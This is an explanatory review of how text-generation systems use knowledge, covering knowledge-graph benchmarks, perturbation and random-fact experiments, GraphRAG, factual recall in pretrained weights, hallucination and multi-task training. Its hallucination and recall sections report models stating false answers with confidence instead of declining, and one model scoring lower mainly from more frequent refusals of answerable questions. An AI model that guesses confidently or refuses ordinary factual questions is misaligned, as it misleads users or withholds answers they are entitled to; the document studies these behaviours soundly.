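Yu and colleagues collected BLEU scores from 14 experiments and compared each graph system with the best competitor they classed as having no graph. The differences below are recalculated from each pair of scores.

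| Task or data | Without graph | With graph | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from given words (CommonGen) | 28.60 | 30.90 | +2.30 |
| Explaining senseless statements | 15.70 | 17.10 | +1.40 |
| Explaining what happened between events | 9.62 | 11.62 | +2.00 |
| Descriptions of entities | 24.90 | 30.00 | +5.10 |
| Story endings, an earlier graph system | 8.25 | 9.36 | +1.11 |
| Story endings, GRF | 10.40 | 11.00 | +0.60 |
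| Stories, triples as sentences | 14.10 | 14.30 | +0.20 |
| Stories about pictures | 3.18 | 3.23 | +0.05 |
| Scientific abstracts | 12.20 | 14.30 | +2.10 |
| Scientific writing, PaperRobot | 9.20 | 13.00 | +3.80 |
| Reddit dialogue | 1.62 | 2.46 | +0.84 |
| "EMNLP" dialogue | 32.45 | 30.84 | −1.61 |
| "ICLR" dialogue | 6.74 | 6.94 | +0.20 |
| Questions about stories | 19.79 | 21.07 | +1.28 |

The survey's listed BLEU gains of 1.60 for senseless statements, 4.30 for entity descriptions and 1.90 for scientific abstracts don't match its own scores. Correcting them raises the average gain from the reported 1.32 to 1.38. The median is 1.20. Neither number is very informative, because the same BLEU gain matters more on some tasks than on others. On Reddit dialogue, for example, a gain of 0.84 raises the score by about half. That gain came from ConceptFlow, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues presented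 in *Grounded Conversation Generation as Guided Traverses in Commonsense Knowledge Graphs*. ConceptFlow also beat chatbots based on GPT-2 while using 70% fewer weights.

The survey's choice of baselines is a bigger problem than its arithmetic. On CommonGen, it compares KG-BART with a different pretrained model, T5. Against BART, the gain is 4.60 instead of 2.30. For explaining events, the baseline is a GPT-2 with extra commonsense training, which did slightly worse than the ordinary GPT-2. Against the ordinary GPT-2, the gain should be 1.82.

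In the comparison on entity descriptions, the model described as having "no graph" did read the graph. *ENT-DESC* (2020), the source of those scores, also tested a model that received only the names of the relevant entities, which scored 24.2. The score of 30.0 comes from a graph model that also replaced names with placeholders during generation. Without placeholders, the graph model scored 26.4, and the names-only model did better on all six of the other automatic measures. The benefit of the graph depended heavily on how the system handled names. An ordinary sequence-to-sequence model that read the triples as a list scored 6.8.

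Graphs also lack most of the concepts people use when they write. Yu and colleagues found that ConceptNet contained between 21.1% and 25.1% of the concepts in human-written outputs for three tasks. Only 5.7% to 11.4% were within two steps of the input. Taking more steps would reach more of the right concepts, but also many more irrelevant ones.

### Scrambled graphs

If a system performs better because it uses the facts in a graph, replacing them with false facts should remove the improvement. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this on systems that combine BERT with ConceptNet to answer multiple-choice questions. They trained each system with the real graph, froze its weights, and altered the graph. The table shows one system's accuracy on two sets of questions.

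| Graph during the test | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 56.9% | 66.8% |
| Relations swapped between links | 53.4% | 67.0% |
| Links moved to other entities | 53.4% | 66.6% |
| All but ten links deleted | 52.2% | 66.8% |
| Relations replaced by a trained program | 55.2% | 67.3% |
| Zeros in place of the graph's vector | 53.1% | 64.8% |
| System built without a graph | 53.4% | 62.0% |

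On OpenBookQA, none of the false graphs hurt performance much. Even with zeros in place of the graph's vector, the system kept more than half of its advantage over the one built without a graph. The advantage that remained can't come from looking up facts for the question. Perhaps training with a graph changed how the system reads the text. The rest of the advantage seems to depend on the graph, but not on correct relations. The vectors of the entities may be enough.

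On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, swapping relations alone removed the whole gain. The questions were written from ConceptNet's entities and relations, so a correct link may point directly to the answer. This makes the dataset a favourable test for ConceptNet, but the result still shows that a system can depend on the right links.

The trained program in the fifth row was rewarded for choosing false relations that kept the system's answers correct. Its success therefore shows only that some nonsensical graphs work nearly as well as the real one, not that any nonsensical graph would. Raman and colleagues also note that ConceptNet contains wrong relations, which their changes sometimes corrected, and that tolerance of errors is useful when nobody can clean a graph by hand.

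The experiment also weakens the argument that paths explain a system's answers. Raman and colleagues took questions that a second system had answered correctly and showed people the paths it had weighted most highly. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the real graph scored about 0.36 for making sense and 0.08 to 0.11 for relevance to the question and answer. The raters agreed only slightly, but hardly any of them found the paths useful.

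### Random facts

Raman and colleagues changed the graph only after training, so their systems could not adapt. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, used random facts in both training and testing. They ran five systems, all of which add facts to BERT-like models, on 12 datasets. They used facts that matched the text, facts drawn at random, and in some cases random numbers. The table gives F1 scores for three systems.

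| System and task | BERT alone | Matching facts | Random facts | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, finding medical terms | 92.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| ERNIE, classifying entities | 73.6 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| LUKE, answering questions about a passage | 90.9 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.3 |

The matching facts made no visible difference. The first column is less informative because ERNIE and LUKE had already learned about entities during pretraining, which may explain their lead over BERT. Fu and colleagues limit their conclusion to facts added during the later, task-specific training, and accept that adding knowledge during pretraining has had some success. They suspect that the systems treat complicated facts as noise, and that noise can help a little by making the training examples more varied.

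To fix this, they use simpler facts. For a sentence about the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, they add the triple (Grumpy Cat, cat, animal), taking the broader concept from WordNet, a dictionary-like network of 117,000 concepts. On FewRel, where the task is to identify the relation between two entities, BERT alone had an F1 of 84.9. Adding the correct triples raised it to 87.3 and adding random ones lowered it to 83.4, so the model evidently used the facts. On a second dataset, the correct triples raised F1 by only half a point over BERT, and the scores with random triples varied too much between runs for a firm comparison.

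Neither study tested a system that writes text, so the gains of CCM, GRF and KG-BART could still come from correct facts or from having a list of related words. If someone changed (volcano, made of, lava) to (volcano, afraid of, lava), GRF would still find "lava" within two steps of the input and could still copy it. The graph would then serve the same purpose as the topic words in the dry-skin chatbot. Giving GRF the same 200 words without any links would help distinguish between the two explanations.

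### Graphs as an index for language models

A current language model can take facts as ordinary text in its prompt, so it doesn't need a special graph encoder. Fu and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT on part of a relation-identification dataset. Adding all the matching triples from Wikidata, a large public database, left accuracy at 88%, while adding one simple triple per entity, like the Grumpy Cat one, raised it to 92%. A four-point difference on part of a dataset is weak evidence, but it agrees with their other results, in which a few clear facts helped more than many loosely relevant ones.

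Systems now more often use the graph to find passages of text. GraphRAG, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, uses a language model to extract entities and relations from a collection of documents. It then groups closely connected entities and summarizes each group in advance. These summaries help answer questions about the whole collection, such as what its main themes are, which no single passage answers.

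HippoRAG 2 (2025) is aimed more at questions that need several passages. Suppose someone asks where the director of *Blade Runner* was born. One passage states that Ridley Scott directed the film, and another that he was born in South Shields. The second passage doesn't mention the film, so a search for text similar to the question may miss that passage. A graph connects both passages to Ridley Scott.

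HippoRAG 2 finds such connections with personalized PageRank, a version of the method Google developed to rank web pages. An imaginary walker starts at the entities in the question and, at each step, either follows a random link or jumps back to the start. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there. For a question that mentions only *Blade Runner*, in a chain linking the film to Ridley Scott and Scott to South Shields, a 50% chance of jumping back gives the three nodes scores of 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08. South Shields gets a positive score without appearing in the question, while a node with no connection to the film gets zero.

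If one passage contains the whole answer, a plain search can find it without a graph. A graph can also introduce errors, because the program that extracts the links makes mistakes. This is why extracted triples were less useful than the original articles for answering the film questions of Miller and colleagues. GraphRAG and HippoRAG 2 reduce this risk by keeping the original text alongside the graph, so that the language model can read more than the triples.

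## Pretraining: knowledge carried in the weights

A language model trained on enough text about volcanoes can mention lava without a knowledge graph that links the two words. Pretraining stores the link in the model's weights, θ, so neither the input X nor the added knowledge K has to supply it. Since 2019, researchers have measured how many facts models can recall from their weights. Current models recall most common facts, but they do much worse on rare ones, lack facts newer than their training data, and often guess when they should decline to answer.

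### How predicting text stores facts

A language model picks up facts during pretraining, as it learns to predict missing text. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) illustrates this with T5, an encoder-decoder that learned by filling gaps. Given "President Franklin … born … January 1882", T5 should fill the gaps with "D. Roosevelt was" and "in".

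From grammar alone, a model can infer that the first gap probably contains a name and a verb. If 1,000 names fit equally well, the loss for the right one is log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. A model that has stored the link between Franklin, the presidency and Roosevelt can reduce this loss to almost zero. Models trained to predict the next token can lower their loss in the same way, so they too store facts as a by-product of training.

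Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, study a very simple form of such storage, a single table of weights W. Each input, such as a city, has a vector e, and each output, such as a country, has a vector u. The memory returns the output with the highest score:

score(u, e) = u · (W e)

A simple way to fill W is to add up one small table for each fact, made by multiplying every number in u by every number in e. Suppose Paris is (1, 0), Tokyo is (0, 1), France is (2, 1) and Japan is (1, 2). With both facts added, W turns Paris into (2, 1), which scores 5 with France and 4 with Japan. If we add a third fact, with Rome as (1, 1) and Italy as (0, 3), W turns Paris into (2, 4), which scores 8 with France and 12 with Italy. Italy wrongly becomes the top match for Paris because the vectors for Paris and Rome overlap. Training finds better weights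 than this rule does, by raising each correct score only just above the competing scores.

A transformer contains many such tables. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites studies that trace facts to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and work much like a key-value memory. But *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) reports that models with these layers removed could store about as much after enough training, so attention layers can evidently hold facts too.

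A model may store a fact but still have trouble retrieving it. Allen-Zhu and Li cite earlier experiments with biographies of invented people. A model trained on a single fixed biography of each person could memorize it word for word but answer almost no questions about it. Training on many differently worded biographies of each person made the facts usable for answering questions.

### Fill-in-the-blank tests

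*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT's recall of facts by turning triples into sentences with one word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___". Without any further training, BERT ranked about 21,000 candidate words for each blank. The table shows the percentage of blanks for which its first choice was right, next to the percentage for a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer for each relation.

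| Kind of fact | Most frequent answer | BERT, 110 million weights | BERT, 340 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 4.6 | 14.9 | 16.1 |
| Date of birth | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| One-to-one relations, such as capitals | 1.8 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| Many-to-many relations | 22.0 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| Everyday knowledge from ConceptNet | 4.8 | 15.6 | 19.2 |

BERT predicted capitals well but dates of birth very poorly, and it barely beat the baseline on many-to-many relations. Its wrong answers were still usually of the right type. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it assigned a probability of about 17% each to Rome and to the correct answer, Florence. An Italian name is enough to suggest both cities, and Petroni and colleagues warn that BERT may have learned which words occur together without learning the facts.

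Later tests support this warning. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) added "not" to the sentences or put a misleading word in front of them, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". BERT's accuracy dropped sharply after these changes, according to a review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021).

The tests could also miss facts that BERT had stored, because they used one fixed wording per relation and accepted only single-word answers. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) put a few completed examples of the same relation before the blank, which greatly improved the predictions. The weights were the same, so the earlier prompts had missed much of the knowledge stored in them.

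### Answering questions without documents

A more practical test is to ask the model ordinary questions and give it nothing else, which Roberts and colleagues call closed-book question answering. They trained T5 further on pairs of questions and answers, without the documents that normally accompany them, then tested it on new questions from Natural Questions, WebQuestions and TriviaQA. The first two datasets contain questions that people typed into a search engine, and TriviaQA comes from quiz websites. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the expected answer.

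| Weights | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| 11 billion, with extra practice on names and dates | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |

Larger models did better on every test. In the extra training in the last row, the model filled in names and dates removed from Wikipedia sentences. This helped more on TriviaQA than increasing the model from 3 to 11 billion weights. The best system that searched documents scored 41.5 on Natural Questions and 42.4 on WebQuestions, so a model with no access to documents came fairly close.

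Exact matching also understated T5's accuracy. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that had been marked wrong and found that only 62% were actually wrong. Some of the rest differed from the expected answer only in phrasing, such as "Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew" for "Kate Mulgrew". Correcting for such cases and excluding questions that nobody could answer without more context raised the score on Natural Questions from the mid-thirties to 57.8.

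### How many facts fit

Estimating how much a model can store requires knowing exactly how much information its training text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore invented people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender. A city chosen from 200 takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, and all six facts together take 47.6 bits. They trained models with up to half a billion weights on these biographies and calculated from the loss how many bits each model had learned.

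After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. Depth, width and type of transformer made little difference. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per weight. Capacity for useful facts fell much further, by a factor of 20, when seven-eighths of the training text contained useless random facts. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

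If these ratios hold for a model with 7 billion weights, it can store 14 billion bits at best. Dividing by 47.6 gives the number of people whose six facts would fit, ignoring the space their names take up:

| Training | Bits per weight | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 | 294 million |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 147 million |
| 100 exposures, mostly useless text | 0.05 | 7 million |
| The same, with useful text marked | 0.5 | 74 million |

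The first row amounts to about 1.8 billion separate facts. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain, though they base this on word counts and did not measure the knowledge in those texts. The third row is probably closer to ordinary training on web pages, where most text has few facts worth storing.

Other estimates differ somewhat. Li cites one of 3.6 bits per weight from Morris and colleagues (2025), which counts memorized data and not only facts that a model can give in an answer. Giorlandino and colleagues derived an exact limit for their single table. If the vectors have d numbers and there are p facts, the largest possible p satisfies

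p × ln p = d² / 2

With d = 1,000, the table has a million weights and can hold about 46,500 facts. Storing a fact means specifying one of 46,500 outputs, which takes 15.5 bits, so the table stores roughly 0.72 bits per weight. The formula is exact only for very large tables, and smaller ones held somewhat more in experiments. A real network also trains the vectors and has many layers, so its higher number of bits per weight doesn't contradict this one. In both, the number of bits stored is roughly proportional to the number of weights.

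Li found the same kind of limit in finished models, using questions from very easy to extremely obscure. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, a tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted the score better than the number used for each token. Newer models recalled hardly more than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain of 0.13 points a month could be chance, but the data are also consistent with a gain of up to about 4 points a year. Better training methods have made small models much better at reasoning, but a model can't work out a fact such as a founding date by reasoning, so it has to store it.

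### Rare facts

Capacity can't be the only limit, because models fail on many facts that would easily fit. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those that had 10,000.

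People given the relevant text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, so removing the documents probably caused the drop. Their counts of relevant documents are rough, since only 60% of the documents they checked had any relevant information.

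In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why size helps with rare material. In their simplified network, training favours features (patterns the network can represent) in order of

utility = how often the task occurs × how much the feature reduces its error

Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and has two features that reduce its error by 1 and 0.25. A rare task makes up the other 10% and has one feature that reduces its error by 1. Multiplying each reduction by its task's share of the data gives utilities of 0.9, 0.225 and 0.1, so a network with room for two features learns both features of the common task. A network needs room for three to also learn the rare task's feature.

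Smaller networks briefly learned the rare task each time it appeared, but training on common tasks erased it before it appeared again. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks well, so further training on those tasks changed the weights less, and the networks retained the rare one. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. They tested invented tasks rather than single facts, so the explanation is plausible but unproven for facts.

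Kandpal and colleagues expected that making models larger would not be a workable remedy by itself. Extending the trend for BLOOM, they estimated that matching people on rare questions would take a quadrillion weights, or a quintillion by another figure in the same paper. This now looks too pessimistic. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) describe both Natural Questions and TriviaQA as saturated, meaning that models do too well on them for the scores to tell the models apart. Some of those questions may have been in the training data, but Li also found good recall of obscure facts. GPT-5.5 scored 67% on his second-hardest group, made up of facts that a model with a trillion weights got wrong. On the hardest group, which includes questions such as the research field of a computer scientist with few citations, the best models scored 22% to 28%, partly by lucky guessing.

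### The training cutoff

Pretraining text comes from before a training cutoff, and the weights stay the same after training while the world changes. Roberts and colleagues give the example of a question asking for the secretary of state for Northern Ireland. The expected answer was Karen Bradley, but T5 generated the name of her predecessor, James Brokenshire. T5 had stored a fact that was once true, and the question didn't specify a year.

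Models are also likely to store facts from shortly before the cutoff poorly, since few documents in the training data mention them. Li has asked successive models about Hackergame, a yearly hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly listed 19 challenges from 2023.

Roberts and colleagues point out that the training objective doesn't guarantee that a model learns any particular fact, and that it offers no direct way to update or remove one. Developers can train a model further on new facts, which causes other problems, or include the facts in the prompt. Most tests of recall cover only facts that don't change, so a high score doesn't show that a model is up to date.

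### Why models guess

When a fact is missing from its weights, a model may give a false answer instead of declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, a term with a slightly different meaning in summarization.

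Their explanation begins with pretraining. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the birthdays that come up in further text of the same kind will then be ones that the training text never mentioned. The model can't know these dates. But it has learned to imitate text in which people state birthdays, so it states one too. For facts that follow no pattern, the bound is

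rate of false statements ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching actual frequencies, and is usually small after pretraining. With s = 0.2, 364 wrong dates, a billion examples and δ = 0, the model will make false statements at least 19% of the time.

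Later training could teach the model to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong. "I don't know" scores zero, so a guess with even a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score. They propose announcing a confidence threshold t with each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. If a model is 80% confident, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should decline. At 95% confidence, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer.

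False statements are not inevitable, since a program could answer from a fixed list and otherwise reply "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues accept this and limit the bound to models that closely match their training text. The bound also assumes that facts are random, but many are partly predictable, as Conti's Italian birthplace was. Some false answers are not caused by missing facts. The same open model counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while a related model that spelled the word out counted correctly.

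The argument about benchmarks has weaker support than the mathematics. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but they did not test whether models trained under different scoring rules guess less.

### Recall in recent models

Two tests from late 2025 count wrong answers separately from declined ones, and both use questions chosen to be difficult. Haas and colleagues cleaned up an older set, SimpleQA, and where possible kept questions that three leading models had all got wrong. The closed-book part of the FACTS suite (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) contains questions on topics that many users ask about but that five strong open models all failed, such as who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The answers are all in Wikipedia, so the models had probably seen them in training.

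The figures in the table are percentages. The "wrong" column is what remains after subtracting correct and declined answers, and for FACTS it may include a few answers that the grading model could not grade.

| Test and model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 |
| SimpleQA Verified: GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 |
| SimpleQA Verified: GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 |
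| SimpleQA Verified: Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 |
| FACTS: Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 22.2 | 1.4 |
| FACTS: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 34.9 | 1.9 |
| FACTS: GPT-5 | 55.7 | 31.0 | 13.3 |
| FACTS: Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5 | 55.5 | 14.0 |
| FACTS: GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 16.4 | 67.6 |

Google researchers made both tests, and for FACTS a Gemini model drafted the answers and graded the replies. People checked the answers, and a mixed panel of grading models produced the same ranking, but Gemini could still have some advantage.

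Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini declined most questions, although their developers faced the same benchmarks as everyone else. So right-or-wrong scoring may encourage guessing, but it doesn't force developers to train models that guess. A model that declines often can still be unreliable when it answers. Claude Opus 4 got only 54% of the questions it answered right, about the same as GPT-5.

The ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer on SimpleQA Verified loses one point, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 11.7 per hundred questions and Claude Opus 4 scores 2.9. If it loses nine points, Claude Opus 4 is far ahead, but both models would have scored higher by declining every question. The comparison is a little unfair because the prompts didn't mention a penalty.

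Newer models have raised the scores further. On Li's questions, which include many easy ones, GPT-5.5 got 82.6% and Claude Fable 5 got 80.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 got 61.9%, less than the 73.5% of the older Opus 4.6. Li attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals, which he scores like wrong answers. Reasoning before answering added 2.3 points on average, mostly on questions of medium difficulty. It seems to help a model find a stored fact, but it made no difference on the most obscure facts.

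### When a short input is enough

In 2016, Miller and colleagues used a database to answer film questions, such as who directed *Blade Runner*. A current model can answer them from its weights, even though the answers are still missing from the input. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) described TriviaQA and Natural Questions as saturated, and its new questions had to be much more obscure to be difficult. Yu and colleagues' claim that the input alone provides too little knowledge is therefore much weaker for common knowledge. Pretraining also made summaries more factual in the experiment by Maynez and colleagues.

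Even with the knowledge in a pretrained model's weights, the input text is often not enough for questions about obscure facts. Without tools, the best model in the test by Haas and colleagues got more than four in ten questions wrong, while models that could use tools such as search answered nearly all of them correctly. The weights also lack recent events and anything else that was never in the training text, such as a driver's distance to the nearest café or what a user means by a vague request.

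The user may have no way to tell whether an answer is right. A system that searches documents can usually show where it found a fact. Roberts and colleagues note that T5 could not do this, and that it produced realistic-looking answers when it was unsure.

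## Extra training tasks and further training on new facts

Pretraining teaches a model whatever helps it predict its training text, and that may leave out a skill or fact that a particular job requires. Developers can fill such gaps by training the model further, either on an extra task, such as picking the passage that a good reply should use, or on more text, such as recent news. Both methods store the knowledge in the model's weights, θ. Extra tasks have usually brought small gains. Training on new documents can add facts, but it can also make a model forget facts it already had.

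### Adding a second loss

Multi-task learning trains a network on several tasks at once. The usual loss is

L(θ) = L_generation(θ) + λ × L_auxiliary(θ)

where L_generation is the negative log-likelihood of the correct output, L_auxiliary is the loss on the extra task, and λ sets how much the extra task counts. The tasks share weights, so whatever the network learns from the auxiliary task can change its output on the main one.

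An auxiliary task can help because the generation loss scores only the output words. For example, a chatbot might choose one of ten passages before each reply. In one training example, a person read a passage about gelato and replied, "Me too, I love it!" This reply is about equally likely whichever passage the chatbot chooses, so the generation loss barely guides the choice. If the data also records which passage the person used, the developers can add a loss for the choice itself. Raising the probability of the right passage from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers that loss from 2.30 to 0.22.

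Yu and colleagues list many such tasks, including extracting keywords, predicting missing links in a knowledge graph and choosing a path through one. Other systems use a knowledge base to produce extra training outputs automatically, so people don't have to write them, but these outputs are often wrong.

### Summaries, entailment and questions

*Soft Layer-Specific Multi-Task Summarization with Entailment and Question Generation* (Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018) added two training tasks to a summarizer modelled on the pointer-generator. In entailment generation, the network writes a sentence that follows logically from another, which should discourage unsupported statements. In question generation, it writes a question about a sentence, which should help it find important details. The data for these tasks contained no summaries.

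Training alternates between batches of the three tasks. Each task has its own network, but a penalty keeps some of the networks' weights close together:

L = L_summary + γ × ‖θₛ − ψₛ‖

Here θₛ and ψₛ are corresponding weights in the summarizer and an auxiliary network, ‖θₛ − ψₛ‖ is the distance between them, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This is called soft sharing. Guo and colleagues applied it to the attention and to the layers furthest from the words, which tend to represent meaning.

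The table shows ROUGE scores for single-sentence summaries (Gigaword) and summaries of news articles (CNN/Daily Mail).

| Training tasks | Gigaword, ROUGE-1 | Gigaword, ROUGE-2 | CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 | CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 34.26 | 16.40 | 39.56 | 17.52 |
| With entailment | 35.45 | 17.16 | 39.84 | 17.63 |
| With questions | 35.48 | 17.31 | 39.73 | 17.59 |
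| With both | 35.98 | 17.76 | 39.81 | 17.64 |

The gain on news articles is tiny, but people who compared 100 pairs of news summaries found the multi-task summary more relevant in 43 cases and the ordinary one in 22. The entailment task reduced the number of names in the summaries that were not in the article by 17.2%, which is good evidence that it worked as intended. The evidence for the question task is weaker, because that task raised the share of important words that the summaries included from 27.75% to just 28.06%.

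The extra tasks also gave the networks more text to learn from. To test whether this explained the gains, Guo and colleagues trained word vectors on the extra text and gave them to the ordinary summarizer, which still did worse than the multi-task version. The extra text could still explain the gains, since word vectors hold much less than a whole network can learn from the same text.

### Learning which passage to use

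To train a chatbot to choose passages, developers need to know which ones people used. Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018), in *Wizard of Wikipedia*, collected 22,311 conversations that record this. In each, an "apprentice" chats about a topic with a "wizard", who can see Wikipedia passages found by a search program. Before replying, the wizard clicks on the sentence they will use, from about 61 on average, or indicates that they will use none.

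Their chatbot uses attention to score the candidate sentences, picks the best one, and gives it to the decoder along with the conversation. The loss is

L = (1 − λ) × L_generation + λ × L_knowledge

where L_knowledge is the negative log-probability of the sentence the wizard clicked on. The table compares the chatbot with and without this extra loss. F1 measures the overlap of single words with the wizard's reply.

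| Measure | Without extra loss | With extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the wizard's sentence, familiar topics | 13.4% | 21.1% |
| Picked the wizard's sentence, new topics | 11.8% | 14.3% |
| Perplexity, familiar topics | 66.5 | 63.5 |
| Perplexity, new topics | 103.6 | 97.3 |
| F1, familiar topics | 15.9 | 16.9 |
| F1, new topics | 14.3 | 14.4 |

The extra loss helped, but a transformer with no access to Wikipedia had lower perplexity than either version, at 41.8 on familiar topics and 87.0 on new ones. Using the wrong sentence was apparently worse than using none. When the chatbot trained with the extra loss was given the sentence the wizard had chosen, its perplexity fell to 23.1 on familiar topics and 32.8 on new ones, so the knowledge was useful but the chatbot had trouble choosing it.

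A separate selector, pretrained on Reddit conversations, picked the wizard's sentence about a quarter of the time. Dinan and colleagues combined it with a decoder, and sometimes withheld the chosen sentence during training so that the decoder would rely on it less. This lowered perplexity to 46.5 and 84.8. On new topics, people who chatted with a system of this two-part design rated it 2.93 out of 5, compared with 2.54 for the transformer without knowledge and 4.34 for a human partner. The system sometimes made odd mistakes, such as saying in a conversation about dairy farming that it loved cow's milk "especially since the iphone is used in the iphone".

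### Letting the real reply guide the choice

Most conversation data doesn't record which fact a person used. *Learning to Select Knowledge for Response Generation in Dialog Systems* (Lian, Xie and colleagues, 2019) infers it from the reply. In one example, someone writes that they have no favourite band but like reading *Twilight*. The chatbot's profile contains three facts: it loves the Red Hot Chili Peppers, it has size six feet, and it wants to be a journalist but sells washers at Sears. The message makes both the band and the journalism plausible. The real reply mentions writing, journalism and washers, so it must draw on the third fact.

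The system therefore computes two probabilities for each fact kᵢ. The prior, p(kᵢ | X), depends only on the message. The posterior, p(kᵢ | X, Y), also depends on the real reply, so it is available only in training. An auxiliary loss, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the prior is from the posterior:

L_KL = sum over all facts of p(kᵢ | X, Y) × log [p(kᵢ | X, Y) / p(kᵢ | X)]

Suppose the posterior assigns probabilities of 0.05 to the band, 0.05 to the feet and 0.9 to the journalism, while the prior assigns them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the loss is −0.12 − 0.03 + 0.73 = 0.58. If training moves the prior to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the loss falls to 0.12. In use, the chatbot has only the prior, which has learned during training to approximate choices made with access to the reply.

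The KL loss alone would also be zero if both distributions gave every fact the same probability. Lian and colleagues add the usual generation loss and a loss that trains the model to predict the reply's words, in any order, from the chosen fact. *Proactive Human-Machine Conversation with Explicit Conversation Goals* (2019) uses the same three losses, and *Sequential Latent Knowledge Selection for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2020) also takes into account the facts chosen earlier in the conversation.

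People rated the replies from 0 to 2. On conversations with personal profiles, the average was 0.70 without added knowledge, 0.81 for a memory network and 0.97 for the new system. On new Wikipedia topics, the averages were 0.76, 0.83 and 0.92. The share of a reply's content words that came from the profile was 5.7% with the memory network and 21.4% with the new system. This shows that the new system used the profiles more, but not that it chose the right facts. Lian and colleagues did not report how often it picked the wizard's sentence, although they could have measured this with the Wikipedia data.

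The survey by Yu and colleagues reports a larger improvement for TaFact, a later system with the same KL loss. On posts from Weibo, TaFact scored 1.81 for matching entities, while CCM, the chatbot with graph attention, scored 1.09. Their scores on BLEU-2, which counts single words and pairs, were closer, at 5.07 for TaFact and 4.75 for CCM. The two systems differ in other ways, so the KL loss may not explain all of the improvement.

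### When tasks interfere

When tasks share weights, the best values for one task can also differ from the best values for another. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and the losses for two tasks are (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². Training a separate network for each task would give weights of 1 and −1, with no loss. A shared weight settles at 0, which leaves each task with a loss of 1. Soft sharing gives each task its own weight and adds a penalty for the gap between them. If the penalty is half the squared gap, the weights settle at 0.5 and −0.5, and each task's own loss is only 0.25.

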